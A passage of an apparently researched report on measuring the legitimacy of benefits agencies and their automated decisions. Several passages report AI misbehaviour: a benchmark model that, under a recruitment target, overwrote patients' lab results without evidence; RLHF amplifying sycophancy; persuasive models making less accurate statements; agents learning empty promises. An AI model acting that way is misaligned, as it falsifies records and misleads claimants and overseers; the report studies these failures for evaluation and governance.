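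Neither explanation covers the rule that stopped payments on the expiry date. Under that rule, people whose forms had arrived on time but were still unread lost income just as if they had sent nothing. If the ministry had kept paying until someone read the form, the backlog would have delayed the checks without suspending anyone who had replied. American states must contact a Medicaid patient when their data are incomplete, but they too can end coverage if the patient does not answer. In both countries, the person receiving benefits bears the risk that a letter or form gets lost.

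New Zealand is evidence against the theory that scores explain everything. Nothing in the ministry's findings suggests that officials earned credit for suspending payments, and overload and bad drafting are enough to explain what happened. But the problem took longer to understand because the ministry had no central count of people who had replied and lost money anyway, so staff had to go through 51,000 files one at a time. In the meantime, according to News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026), the prime minister, Christopher Luxon, assured parliament that automation and the reviews had not led to wrongful cancellations of main benefits. The responsible minister, Louise Upston, first answered "No" to a similar question and later "Possibly". Two days after her answers, the ministry confirmed that it had wrongly suspended some payments.

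Waatea News' *MSD Knew Within Two Days* reports that frontline staff noticed the winter payment problem almost at once. News Wire's *Winter energy payment error was raised inside MSD in April* (2026), an AI-written summary of the ministry's review, dates the first query to 30 April and says senior leaders did not learn the full extent of the problem until 13 August. Managers had told staff that the system was working as the law required, which was true. The ministry then took about four weeks to publish its findings, by which time it had paid the arrears. Robodebt's managers also heard about problems from their own staff early on, but they kept raising debts for years.

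## How legitimacy can be measured

With a central count of the people who replied and lost money anyway, New Zealand's ministry would have found its mistake sooner, but it would not have known whether those people still accepted its decisions. Acceptance is a belief, so researchers have to infer it from what people say in surveys and from what they do after a decision, such as complaining, appealing or giving up.

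### Two working surveys

The Australian Public Service Commission (APSC) has surveyed trust every month since July 2021 by asking people how far they agree with the statement "I can trust Australian public services". About 1,000 adults answer in a normal month, according to APSC's *Trust in Australian public services Technical Appendix 2024-2025*. They belong to an online panel whose members take surveys for small rewards such as gift cards, and the questionnaire is only in English. Quotas make the sample resemble the population in age, gender and location, but they cannot correct for the absence of people who lack English or an internet connection. Those people may also have the most trouble with an online benefits office. The APSC checked its results against a phone survey and other surveys and found no major bias.

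A monthly survey can detect changes quickly, but only large ones. If 62% of 1,000 randomly chosen people trust public services, the true figure could easily be three points higher or lower. A difference of four points or less between two months could easily be due to chance. Pooling a year's 15,000 answers can reveal a change of little more than one point, but those answers take a year to collect. The survey doesn't allow anyone to answer twice within 12 months, so it can't track how a person's trust changes after the government wrongly claims they owe money.

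Changes to the questionnaire can also look like changes in trust. In November 2023 the APSC dropped the answers "somewhat agree" and "somewhat disagree", and the shares of people who trusted and distrusted public services both fell by about three percentage points. Real trust and distrust rarely fall together, so the APSC adjusted its earlier results to match the new scale.

A change to a menu had a larger effect. Until mid-2023, people who had dealt with the Australian Electoral Commission had to find it in a list of about 250 small agencies, and an average of 84 people a year did so. After the APSC moved it to a short list, 1,953 people selected it in a year, and the share who trusted it was about ten percentage points lower. The APSC suspects that the people who had searched the long list held stronger opinions. If so, the small extra effort of searching had distorted the earlier result.

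Dienst Toeslagen, the Dutch benefits agency, surveys its claimants once a year. In its *Belevingsonderzoek toeslaggerechtigden en maatschappelijke intermediairs 2025* (2025), 873 claimants gave the agency a mark out of ten for how it does its work. They also rated nine statements about trust on a five-point scale, including that the agency is honest, that it treats people unequally and that its staff can put themselves in the respondent's position. The average trust score was 3.58. A research firm recruits the panel itself to keep out people who answer surveys for a living. It gives no response rate because many of the people it contacts turn out not to be claimants.

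None of the nine statements is about whether the agency has the right to decide, or whether people should accept a decision they dislike. A claimant may find the staff honest and expert and still reject the rule they apply. Both surveys therefore measure trust more than perceived legitimacy. But researchers can ask about legitimacy directly, as Wang and colleagues did with job seekers.

The Dutch questions have changed too. The agency reworded most of the statements in 2024, so it warns against comparing that year's trust score of 3.51 with the earlier 3.06. It does compare the marks out of ten, which rose from 6.05 to 6.74, but that question had also changed. It no longer named the tax authority, from which the agency had separated, and some of the rise may come from the change of name.

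### What an average leaves out

The claimants' average mark rose from 6.10 in 2015 to 6.64 in 2019, so an official who relied on it would have seen improvement while the agency was still demanding that parents repay whole years of childcare benefit over small errors. The mark fell to 6.03 in 2021, after the scandal had brought down the cabinet.

Even very low marks from the parents who later got compensation would barely have changed the survey's overall mark. The survey covers four benefits and now gives each a quarter of the weight. About 665,000 people received childcare benefit in 2021. Even if all 44,000 compensated parents had been claiming that year, they would have been less than 7% of recipients. If each had given a 1 instead of a 6.5, the average for childcare benefit would have dropped by 0.36 and the overall mark by only 0.09.

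When a small share of people lose all trust, the average score barely moves, however large the sample. It is more useful to report the share of people with very low scores, and to separate out the results for people to whom something bad has happened. But a general survey reaches few of them. If 1% of claimants have lost all trust, a sample of 873 will include about nine, and could easily include three or fifteen by chance. An agency that wants to know about people with debts should draw a separate sample from its list of debtors.

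Panteia's *Hoe burgers toeslagen ervaren* (2026), an evaluation for the Dutch finance ministry, shows the value of comparing claimants by how much repayments affected them. Claimants were fairly satisfied on average with how the agency handled repayments, but those whose finances suffered badly were mostly dissatisfied, while those who hardly noticed the repayment were mostly satisfied. According to the evaluation, a stable average hides a group with lasting difficulties.

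Surveys of current claimants miss people who have stopped claiming, and this can raise the average trust score. For example, an agency might have 1,000 claimants, of whom 900 rate their trust at 4 out of 5 and 100 rate it at 1, for an average of 3.7. If 60 of those 100 give up their benefits over the next year and nobody changes their mind, the average among the remaining 940 is 3.87. The agency could report this as a rise in trust.

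To find such people, researchers have to survey the general population. *In contact of uit beeld* ("In contact or out of sight"; Van Noije, Geurkink and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Dutch panel drawn from a random sample of households. Of the 3,250 adults invited, 2,603 took part. About 5% said they had not used a benefit, service or subsidy to which they were entitled in the past year. The 5% includes people who did not use subsidies such as those for making a home more sustainable, so it does not measure how many people fear the benefits agency.

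Of those who had also been in contact with a government organisation, 29% said the contact was the reason they did without. They gave this reason regardless of how satisfied they had been with the contact, so a satisfaction question at the end of a phone call might not identify them. The group is small, and the results are uncertain. Van Noije and colleagues also warn that people who resist the system may be less willing to answer surveys, so the 5% figure may be too low.

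### Questionnaires and indicators for algorithms

General trust surveys don't cover software, but researchers have begun to write questionnaires that do. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) presents a bilingual survey for university students in Bangladesh, with scenarios about ride-sharing, beauty filters, targeted advertising, study recommendations and AI assistants. The survey is designed to find out how users notice unfair results, how harms and benefits affect their judgement, and what control they expect to have.

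Some researchers distinguish informational fairness (whether people think they received enough information) from the perceived fairness of the procedure and from people's overall verdict. An agency needs this distinction because a single score could be equally low for a fair procedure that nobody explained and an unfair one that was explained clearly. One study found that people rate an algorithm as fairer when its result favours them, even if they have read that it is biased against some groups. An agency could therefore improve its fairness score just by approving more claims. Comparing scores only among people who were refused, before and after a change to the system, would largely avoid this problem.

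The questionnaire would need new questions and new tests before a benefits office could use it, because a claimant can't ignore a refusal the way a student can ignore an irritating advertisement.

Some indicators of fairness can be tracked without questionnaires. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops with nine employees of Kiva, a non-profit website where people lend small sums to borrowers around the world and software recommends loans. The workshops covered how to tell whether the recommendations were fair, and the researchers sorted the employees' ideas into fair treatment, process and outcomes. For treatment, Kiva could track how much information lenders see about a borrower. For process, it could track how many lenders search for themselves instead of following recommendations. For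 outcomes, it could compare how often different groups of borrowers get their loans funded.

When Kiva's employees had to choose three key indicators, the most popular were lender conversion, roughly the share of lenders who go on to lend, and the funding rate of loans about to expire or nearly complete. A lending site would track conversion even if fairness were not one of its goals, although more lending helps borrowers. The employees also struggled to say how Kiva could measure whether people felt fairly treated.

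No borrowers or lenders took part, which the researchers attribute to privacy rules and the difficulty of reaching borrowers in many countries and languages. The workshops therefore tested designing indicators with staff who know the people affected. Staff may guess wrong about those people, as non-claimants did when Dong and colleagues asked them to predict claimants' views on AI.

### Complaints, appeals and reversals

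Complaints provide early evidence about a system's legitimacy. The responsible Australian department's complaints system was under strain about three months after the mass mailing of Robodebt letters began. Complaints also describe faults that survey designers did not think to ask about.

The number of complaints is a poor guide to how many people are unhappy. About 8% of respondents to the survey by van Noije and colleagues had complained or formally objected to a government organisation in the past year, and people with higher education were more likely to do so. People with little education, low incomes or a migration background were more inclined to avoid contact with government. A complaints count therefore gives the most weight to people who know how to deal with officials. A rise in complaints can also be a good sign, because it may mean that more people expect an answer.

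Totals can also mislead when the mix of cases changes. According to Panteia, formal objections to the Dutch benefits agency fell from 27,600 in 2021 to 17,000 in 2024, while objections about debt collection rose from 2,693 to 5,602.

An appeal is a clearer sign of disagreement than a complaint, but a low appeal rate can mean either acceptance or despair. These two invented offices have the same rate:

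| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims refused | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who think their refusal was wrong | 50 | 400 |
| Share of those people who appeal | 80% | 10% |
| Appeals | 40 | 40 |
| People who disagree but do not appeal | 10 | 360 |

The appeal rate is the share of people who disagree with a decision multiplied by the share of those people who appeal. Both offices have a rate of 4%, and nobody can work out the two factors from that number alone. The simplest solution is to ask people who didn't appeal whether they disagree with the refusal. Among 100 of them chosen at random, about one would disagree at Office A and about 38 at Office B. Even a survey this small would show the difference, unless the people who didn't appeal out of despair also refuse to talk to the researcher.

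Van Noije and colleagues report that, of the people who had neither taken action nor deliberately avoided the government, nearly three-quarters said they had no problem and about 5% thought that action would not help. That belief was the most common reason for doing nothing among those who did have a problem. People in the general population who stay silent are therefore mostly content. But most of these respondents had no refusal to appeal against, so the proportions could be very different among people who had one.

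The reversal rate, the share of appeals that succeed, measures how often reviewers find mistakes in the cases they see. If half of an office's 40 appeals succeed, the office has made at least 20 wrongful refusals. To estimate the rest, an independent reviewer has to recheck a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. Agencies can also keep reversals off the record by conceding before a ruling, as an Australian department tried to do when it recalculated Madeleine Masterton's debt as zero. Reversals that are recorded come late because they have to wait for a ruling.

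### Repeat claims, take-up and lost time

Repeat applications can appear within weeks of a refusal, and an agency can count them from its own records. They indicate that people did not accept the refusal, or at least did not treat it as final, although some people reapply only because their circumstances have changed. Some people who never reapply disagree just as strongly as those who do, so a fall in repeat applications, like a fall in appeals, can mean either that more people accept the decisions or that more have given up.

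Take-up of benefits reflects the people who gave up on claiming them, but it changes slowly, and estimates take even longer to appear. The first Dutch monitor of unclaimed benefits, covering 2021, came out in 2025, and the figures for 2022 and 2023 were still being prepared when Panteia reported in May 2026.

Low take-up also has many causes besides distrust. An estimated 11.8% of people entitled to the Dutch healthcare benefit did not receive it in 2021, compared with 3.4% for childcare benefit. If take-up measured trust, childcare benefit would have been the country's most trusted benefit in the same year that the cabinet resigned over it. Money is a likelier explanation, because the average childcare benefit was €5,360, against €1,146 for healthcare, and many parents could not have afforded to work without it. Take-up figures also miss distrust among people who do claim. Some claimants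 told Panteia's researchers that they were afraid to spend their benefits in case the agency wanted them back.

Researchers can measure administrative burden more directly by the time and money claimants spend. An agency can see immediately how long people wait on the phone and how many documents it asks for. Its phone records would include Ana's calls but not an evening spent looking for payslips, so researchers also need to ask claimants how much time they spent. They should ask about the time relatives spent helping too, because about 15–17% of Dutch claimants had help with an application or a change in 2024.

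Averages are also misleading here. If nine people need ten minutes each and one needs 20 hours, the average is just over two hours, which describes none of them. Reporting the time needed by the slowest 10% of people would show the problem. Short times can also be a bad sign, because a person who gives up after five minutes lowers the average.

### Whether a person can find out the reason

At the end of 2024, 74% of Dutch claimants said the agency's calculations were clear. This measures whether people think they understand the calculations, and they may be mistaken. For a stricter test, researchers could give people a refusal letter and ask which fact decided the case, where the agency got that fact and what would have changed the result. They could then compare the answers with the case file.

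Ana would need to answer that the software counted her February wages in March. Her letter gave only an amount and a deadline, so neither she nor a lawyer who had only the letter could have known the reason. An agency can run this test before it sends the first letter, earlier than it can use the other measures. The results would still overstate how well recipients understand their letters if the people tested were calm volunteers with no debt to worry about. The test also measures only one part of contestability, since someone who knows why the agency refused her may have no practical way to change the decision.

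### What no survey can settle

In 2019, the year the Council of State reversed itself on the all-or-nothing rule, Dutch claimants gave the benefits agency its highest mark since the survey began in 2010. Such marks, high or low, do not determine whether the agency's demands for full repayment were justified or what parents really owed. Normative legitimacy concerns whether an agency has the right to decide. To assess it, people have to check the agency's decisions against the law and then argue about whether the law itself is defensible.

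Auditors can recheck files to estimate whether an agency passes Joseph Raz's test, which requires it to be a better guide to what people owe than their own calculations. Beetham's second level of legitimacy depends on whether people share the beliefs behind a rule, which researchers can measure with a survey. If nearly everyone thought that wages should count in the month when a person earns them, a law that counted Ana's late pay in March, when she received it, would have a legitimacy deficit in Beetham's terms, even if every claimant obeyed it.

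Shared beliefs can also be prejudiced or wrong. In 2013, after the newspaper reports about Bulgarian gangs, a survey might have found that most Dutch people wanted the agency to inspect foreign parents more often. That result would have measured public opinion, but it would not have given officials the right to discriminate.

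## Putting legitimacy into objectives and evaluations

An agency that measures how people judge its decisions can also reward managers for improving those judgements or train software to improve them. Alternatively, it can rule out certain decisions, test its systems before and after launch, or give the people affected a say in what a system is for.

### A weighted term in the objective

The simplest change is to include legitimacy in the score. A benefits office might earn one point for each claim it closes and lose ten for each complaint that an ombudsman upholds. Its managers then have a reason to avoid complaints, but they can still offset them by closing more claims. If a new rule lets the office close 1,000 more claims but leads to 50 upheld complaints, the office still gains 500 points. A judge in Indiana reasoned similarly when he held that IBM had made up for its late decisions by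 paying the penalties.

A heavier penalty makes that trade less attractive, but it does not control how the office improves its score. Suppose the score includes an average trust rating. Proper hearings raise the rating by a tenth of a point for every 200 staff hours, and friendlier letters do the same for every 20. Letters raise the rating more per hour whatever its weight in the score, so doubling the weight only gives the office a reason to put more hours into letters.

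Chatbot developers have run into this problem. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot in public use whose developers built models to predict when a user would give a thumbs-up. In a small study, the predictions agreed closely with the developers' main measure of quality, but they were unsuitable for training the chatbot directly. Users often gave the thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to an early clarifying question, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. The developers kept the predictions only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers. In a benefits office, the clarifying question may matter most. Asking Ana when she earned her wages would have prevented her debt, but she might not have given the question a thumbs-up.

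In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's choices between answers, then train the language model to score highly on it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this increases sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the model's highest-scoring ones. For example, if 30% of a model's answers agree with a user's mistake but 60% of its top-scoring answers do, training it towards the top scores will make it agree with such mistakes more often. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for users' well-being, notes that OpenAI has rolled back overly flattering updates.

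### A rule that the score cannot override

A hard constraint sets a minimum that better performance elsewhere cannot offset. For example, an agency might require that nobody receive an adverse decision without notice, reasons and an appeal they can realistically use. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes that officials first exclude any use of AI that fails to meet minimum rights, then compare the remaining options on performance and other criteria. Suppose three systems close 10,000, 8,000 and 7,000 claims a month, and only the two slower ones explain their refusals. A weighted score could pick the fastest system, but Ahn's first stage would exclude it. The proposal is conceptual, and Ahn reports no working system or experiment.

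Auditors of Brazil's social security institute (INSS) have made a recommendation of this kind. They want the software to hold off granting a pension when the work record has gaps until the claimant has had a chance to send documents or ask for the decision to go ahead. Taken literally, this would make someone with one doubtful year wait for money that nobody disputes. The federal audit court's remedy is to pay the undisputed amount first, which protects the same right with less delay. A constraint on when a decision becomes final can therefore burden claimants less than one on when payment starts.

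The main danger is that an agency will comply only in form. Indiana's notices gave a reason, but it was "failed to cooperate". The rule needs a definition of "usable" that an outsider can check. For example, the definition could require that eight out of ten ordinary readers can find the deciding fact in the letter, and that no appeal depends on a document the agency could get itself. Ana's letter would fail both tests, because it contained no calculation and the agency could have got the dates she worked from her employer.

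Putting the rule in a software agent's instructions may not be enough. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios in which a language model has a performance target and instructions to respect legal, ethical or safety limits. In one, the model must invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. One model treated the other 25 patients' lab results as data-entry errors, without evidence, and overwrote them. Across 12 models, the share of runs with intentional violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Newer models have since come out, but the range shows that an agency can't assume an agent will follow a rule just because the rule is in its instructions.

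Ahn would enforce the limits outside the model. A separate monitor would block any consequential action that nobody had authorised in advance, and a person would have to approve a restart. In a benefits office, the agent could draft a refusal, but another program would hold the letter unless the file contained a calculation, the source of each figure and a route of appeal. That program could check that reasons were given but not that they were true, so it would have let the overwritten lab results through.

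### Tests before launch and audits afterwards

Before launch, when a mistake can't yet cause anyone to lose income, an agency can test a system on cases whose correct outcome it knows. After launch, audits recheck decisions in real cases, which may differ from the test cases. Amsterdam's pilot shows that this can work if the official who receives the results is willing to stop the project.

*Automated Decision-Making in Government and the Risk to Democratic Norms* (Recanati, 2024) supports independent impact assessments. One of its examples is Takaful, a cash programme for poor families in Jordan that treated electricity use as an indicator of wealth. Poorer families may use more electricity because they cannot afford efficient appliances. Assessors could have found this before launch by visiting a few hundred households and comparing their circumstances with Takaful's results. An agency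 that assesses itself has less reason to look for such problems. Canada's immigration department rated its own visa model as having little or no impact on people's rights.

Audits fail when nobody has to act on them. In October 2023 Brazil's federal comptroller, the CGU, recommended that the INSS set up a formal process for creating, approving and monitoring its automation scenarios and reassess those that put claimants' rights at risk. More than two years later, the INSS's own auditors found no document explaining what each scenario did.

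An agency could decide in advance what it will do if an audit finds too many errors. Suppose it rechecks 400 random denials from each of its ten busiest scenarios every quarter, and switches off any scenario with more than 20 wrongful denials. A scenario with a true error rate of 10% would produce about 40 in the sample and would almost always be switched off. The agency would have to recheck 4,000 files a quarter, a small number for an institute that denies hundreds of thousands of claims. Managers could still raise the limit after a bad quarter, as the INSS's governance committee lowered its automation target in December, so someone else should set the limit.

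### A say over what the system is for

A system can have weights, rules and audits without anyone questioning its purpose. Amsterdam's Participation Council did question it, but could only give advice. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) suggests giving the public authority over the rules themselves. Under "public constitutional AI", a parliament, a regulator or another body that people already recognise would adopt a model's rules in public, publish its reasons and revise the rules through a public procedure. Developers would translate the rules into instructions for the model, and auditors could compare its behaviour with the published text. The idea borrows from Anthropic, which steers its models with a written constitution, but the public, rather than the company, would write the document.

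For a benefits office, people could decide how many needless reviews they would accept to stop one false claim. They could also forbid some uses, as the Participation Council wanted. Claimants may know things that designers do not. Poor families in Jordan, for example, could have pointed out that an old refrigerator raises an electricity bill.

Participation fails when it is only ceremonial or when the wrong people take part. A random panel of 100 adults in a country where one in ten claims a benefit would include about ten claimants, who could lose every vote. A panel drawn only from current claimants would leave out taxpayers and people who had given up after a wrongful refusal. Abiri therefore requires that representation be credible, that the proceedings be public, and that the institution either adopt the proposals or justify departing from them. Even a representative panel could vote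 to discriminate, so its choices also need limits like those in Ahn's first stage.

### Correcting Brazil's indicator

A modest change to a score can remove some of the reward for a bad decision. The INSS auditors counted 543,419 automatic closures in the first half of 2025, including 280,231 denials. In their sample of 261 denied claimants, 78 (29.9%) applied again. At that rate, roughly 84,000 of all the closures would have been followed by another application. Subtracting them would leave about 459,000, or 85% of the reported total.

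The estimate is rough. With a simple random sample of 261, the margin of error alone would give a range from about 68,000 to 99,000. But the auditors took between 35 and 60 files for each type of benefit and did not weight them by the number of denials. If 8 of the 50 maternity applicants in the sample reapplied, compared with 70 of the other 211, and maternity pay made up half of all denials nationally, the true rate would be about 25% and the number of unsettled closures about 69,000. The audit does not give reapplication rates by benefit, so this example shows only how much the mix of benefits could affect the estimate.

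A corrected indicator could be:

settled share = (automatic decisions − automatic denials followed by a new claim) / all claims

In the earlier example, where software wrongly denies the same person twice, the institute's indicator rises from 50% to 50.5%. The corrected indicator falls to 50 out of 101, or 49.5%, so the agency no longer gains from the mistake. The agency would have to wait a few months for each figure, because people need time to reapply.

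The settled share measures whether a decision was final, even if it was wrong. Only 15 of the 78 repeat claims had succeeded, so many of the 84,000 denials may have been correct but badly explained. A more serious problem is that people who give up count as settled. If the wrongly denied claimant never returns, the indicator goes back to 50%, as it would if the decision had been correct. Auditors would need to recheck a random sample of the denials that were not followed by a new claim and subtract the errors they found. If 5% of the remaining 196,000 denials were wrong, that would remove another 9,800.

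Staff decisions need the same correction. Imenes quotes the audit-court judge, Aroldo Cedraz, as warning that counting the cases each employee handles can push employees towards denial, because it looks like the quickest solution. O Popular (2026) reports that the INSS cut its queue from 3.13 million claims in February to 1.55 million in July, in a drive to clear it before the elections. Between January and May, it denied 66.5% more claims a month than in 2021, but it also granted 72.5% more, so denials still made up about half of all decisions. The institute evidently did not cut the queue just by refusing a larger share of claims. These figures do not show how many of the refused applicants will rejoin the queue.

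### Raising trust without deserving it

An agency rewarded for perceived legitimacy can raise it by treating people better, but also by persuading them to accept its decisions, giving them empty explanations or discouraging complaints. Language models make it easier to persuade people and to give them empty explanations, because the models can write a different letter for every claimant.

The best evidence on persuasion comes from politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 19 language models tried to persuade 76,977 people on 707 political issues. Extra training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also made the models' statements less accurate. A claimant who has just lost her income may be harder to persuade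 than someone chatting about tax policy, but she may also find it harder to spot a false statement, because the office usually knows the rules and her file better than she does.

Explanations can also reassure people without informing them. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 Americans to choose the best age to start drawing a Social Security pension. During ten practice cases, one group received useful explanations of the correct answers, another received explanations with no new information, and the rest received none. All of them then solved ten new cases without help. People who had read useful explanations made smaller errors than those who had read empty ones, who did no better than people who had received none. Yet the two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with them, so an office that chose its letters by satisfaction could not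 have distinguished the useful explanations from the empty ones.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people feel they understood an AI system's decisions better and made them trust the system more. By the study's estimates, the feeling of understanding accounted for about 94% of the gain in trust (0.351 × 0.682, out of a total of 0.255). Shymanski's experiment suggests that an agency needs to check whether that feeling is accurate.

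Accurate information about a model can lead people to trust it more than they should. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) describes an experiment based partly on the dispute over England's exam grades. The researchers built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the American bar exam and everyone else would pass. Its accuracy was 93.7%, but a model that passed everybody would have scored 94.8%. The 83 participants judged eight candidates with the model's predictions in front of them. Some saw little more than the candidate's profile and the prediction, while others also saw accurate details such as the model's overall accuracy and the records of similar candidates. None of these details showed how the model worked. Those who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared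 with 69.5% for the others, and followed more of its mistakes.

The experiment was small, and its participants judged other people's results. But it rules out forbidding false statements as a solution, because the misleading details were all true.

Discouraging complaints is the oldest of these methods, and an agent could learn it by accident through automated testing. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) tests agents on a simulated customer who treats any clear promise as a commitment by the company and ends the conversation once the agent has adequately addressed the customer's expectations. If a benefits office trained its agent on simulated claimants like this, the agent could learn to promise refunds that the office never pays. An office can also reassure people without meaning to deceive them, as the Dutch compensation scheme did when it tried to make parents feel believed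 but left their claims unchecked.

Persuasion is not wrong in itself, since a clear explanation should persuade people to accept a correct refusal. But people should accept correct decisions more readily than wrong ones, and an agency can test whether they do by planting mistakes in invented files. The table shows made-up results for two letters, each tested on 100 correct and 100 wrong refusals.

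| | Informative letter | Reassuring letter |
|---|---|---|
| Correct refusals that readers accept | 80 | 95 |
| Wrong refusals that readers accept | 30 | 90 |
| Overall acceptance | 55% | 92.5% |
| Difference between correct and wrong | 50 points | 5 points |

An agency that rewards acceptance of its decisions will choose a reassuring letter over an informative one, even though the informative letter lets most readers recognise a mistake. To favour the informative letter, the agency should reward the difference in acceptance between correct and mistaken decisions. Outsiders should write the test files used to measure this, because an office that wrote its own could plant only obvious mistakes.

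### Testing an agent that does casework

A casework agent would read an applicant's documents, look up records, ask questions and draft or issue a decision. Evidence about older systems only partly applies to such agents. Rystrøm and colleagues' typology of government AI separates agents from hand-coded rules and from models that produce a score. They found that 41% of the papers they reviewed drew broader conclusions than the systems studied in those papers could support. An expert also cannot check a language model by working through its rules by hand.

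An evaluation would therefore have to examine what the agent does over a whole case:

| What to test | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Correct decisions | Use files whose right outcome independent caseworkers have agreed on |
| Fair procedure | Check whether the agent asks for missing facts before refusing and stays within its permissions |
| Usable reasons | Ask ordinary readers which fact decided the case and what would change the result |
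| Pressure from targets | Run the same files with and without a demand to close cases quickly |
| Equal treatment | Present the same facts in different languages, or with poor spelling |
| Correction | See whether the agent changes its decision for new evidence, but not for mere insistence |

Ana's file would be a good test case. An agent that sends the demand for 300 euros fails. An agent that cancels the debt because she sounds upset reaches the right result for a bad reason, and might also cancel the debt of somebody who had hidden a second job. A good agent would ask her or her employer when she earned the money.

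*BABA-Bench* (2026) comes closest to this design. It tests agents that act for patients, in 47 simulated cases based on real ones that expert advocates reviewed. The agent must work out who is responsible, send them the right information and coordinate several parties. A program checks the outcome, the evidence, the permissions and whether the agent did anything prohibited. Claude Opus 5 completed the outcome in 81.6% of its runs, the highest rate of the 14 models tested, but passed every check in only 52.5%. When the researchers supplied a verified route, two models passed more than 90% of the time, so the main difficulty was finding a proper route. The benchmark has no human baseline, and its agents work for the patient, whereas a benefits agent would also have to refuse people fairly.

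*HoosierHelp* (2026) tests models on referrals to social services. Seven models each handled 240 requests from a simulated person, and the researchers scored both the final recommendation and whether the agent's search included all the person's requirements. Every model did better on the recommendation than on the search. If a man without identity papers needs a food bank that is open after work, an agent that searches only for "food bank" may happen to find a suitable one, but the next person it helps this way may travel to a place that turns her away.

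Li and colleagues provide a useful method for testing the effect of pressure from targets. They ran each scenario once with a direct demand for a result and once with only a statement of what a good result would bring. The softer wording reduced Grok 4.20's violations from 69.2% of runs to 56.4%. About half of the scenarios concern healthcare and clinical trials, and four concern social media, but none covers public benefits. The test is also small, so an agent with no violations in 40 scenarios could still have a true failure rate as high as 8.8%. Even a rate of one in 1,000 could wrong 500 people at an agency that decides half a million claims, and ruling out that rate would take about 3,000 scenarios without a violation.

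*Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 1,300 papers on agent benchmarks in January. It checked for realistic public-sector tasks, linked as in a real process, and for figures on cost and fairness. No benchmark met all the criteria. Only 1.9% of the papers reported fairness, 20.7% reported cost, and one paper reported both. The language model that sorted the papers often disagreed with human readers on whether tasks formed a linked process, so the exact counts are uncertain. The review came out before BABA-Bench and HoosierHelp, which fill part of the gap.

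Rystrøm and colleagues also observe that researchers studying the Dutch and Michigan scandals often blame them on too much attention to the decision and too little to the steps before and after it. Benchmarks with simulated people can test some of those steps cheaply, but simulated claimants don't need the money for rent, and they don't give up after two evenings on the phone. An agency would need to try the agent with real claimants, including some whose claims are refused, before letting it send letters on its own.

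### Whether legitimacy should be a target at all

Abiri distinguishes legitimacy from alignment, the question of whether an AI system safely pursues the right objectives. Legitimacy concerns who had the right to set those objectives and whether the people living under them accept that authority. A perfectly benevolent AI could still lack legitimacy, and a higher score could not give its owner the right to rule if nobody had granted it. Ahn similarly argues that justice covers too many things to fit into a single mathematical objective.

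Abiri still wants governments to regulate for legitimacy, but through institutions. He proposes that recognised public bodies make the rules, that agencies explain them in forms people already know, and that everyone has a real chance to challenge a decision. Deadlines for appeals would be short and public, and an agency's silence would not count as a refusal. Reviewers would see the records they need, and a public register would show which appeals had changed the rules. Robodebt's recipients could have learned about the tribunal's ruling against averaging from such a register.

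On this view, resistance is useful information. Suppose 40% of claimants object to a rule that counts late wages in the wrong month. If software persuades most of them to stop, the agency's rating rises and parliament never hears that the rule needs changing. The best reason not to train a system to increase acceptance seems to be that the training would remove the evidence that the system was wrong.

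Leaving the matter to law also has problems. Abiri accepts that law cannot create recognition by decree, and warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which organisations publish policies and hold consultations that change little. He cites survey research from China by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which legality made policies as controversial as online censorship seem more legitimate, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. Fair treatment had a larger effect. Legal forms can therefore raise perceived legitimacy without normative legitimacy, as a reassuring letter can.

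Unlike a score, an independent court can stop an agency. Recanati describes a Polish unemployment programme that classed single mothers as the least employable. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled the programme unconstitutional, and the government said it would end the programme. But courts can be slow, as they were in Australia, and surveys and repeat claims can reveal problems much earlier.

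An agency can measure public trust without making it a target. If trust drops sharply among people with debts, the agency can send auditors to recheck their files, and it doesn't have to pay anyone more for higher ratings. Managers will still prefer good figures to bad ones, so an outside body should run the trust survey and publish the results.
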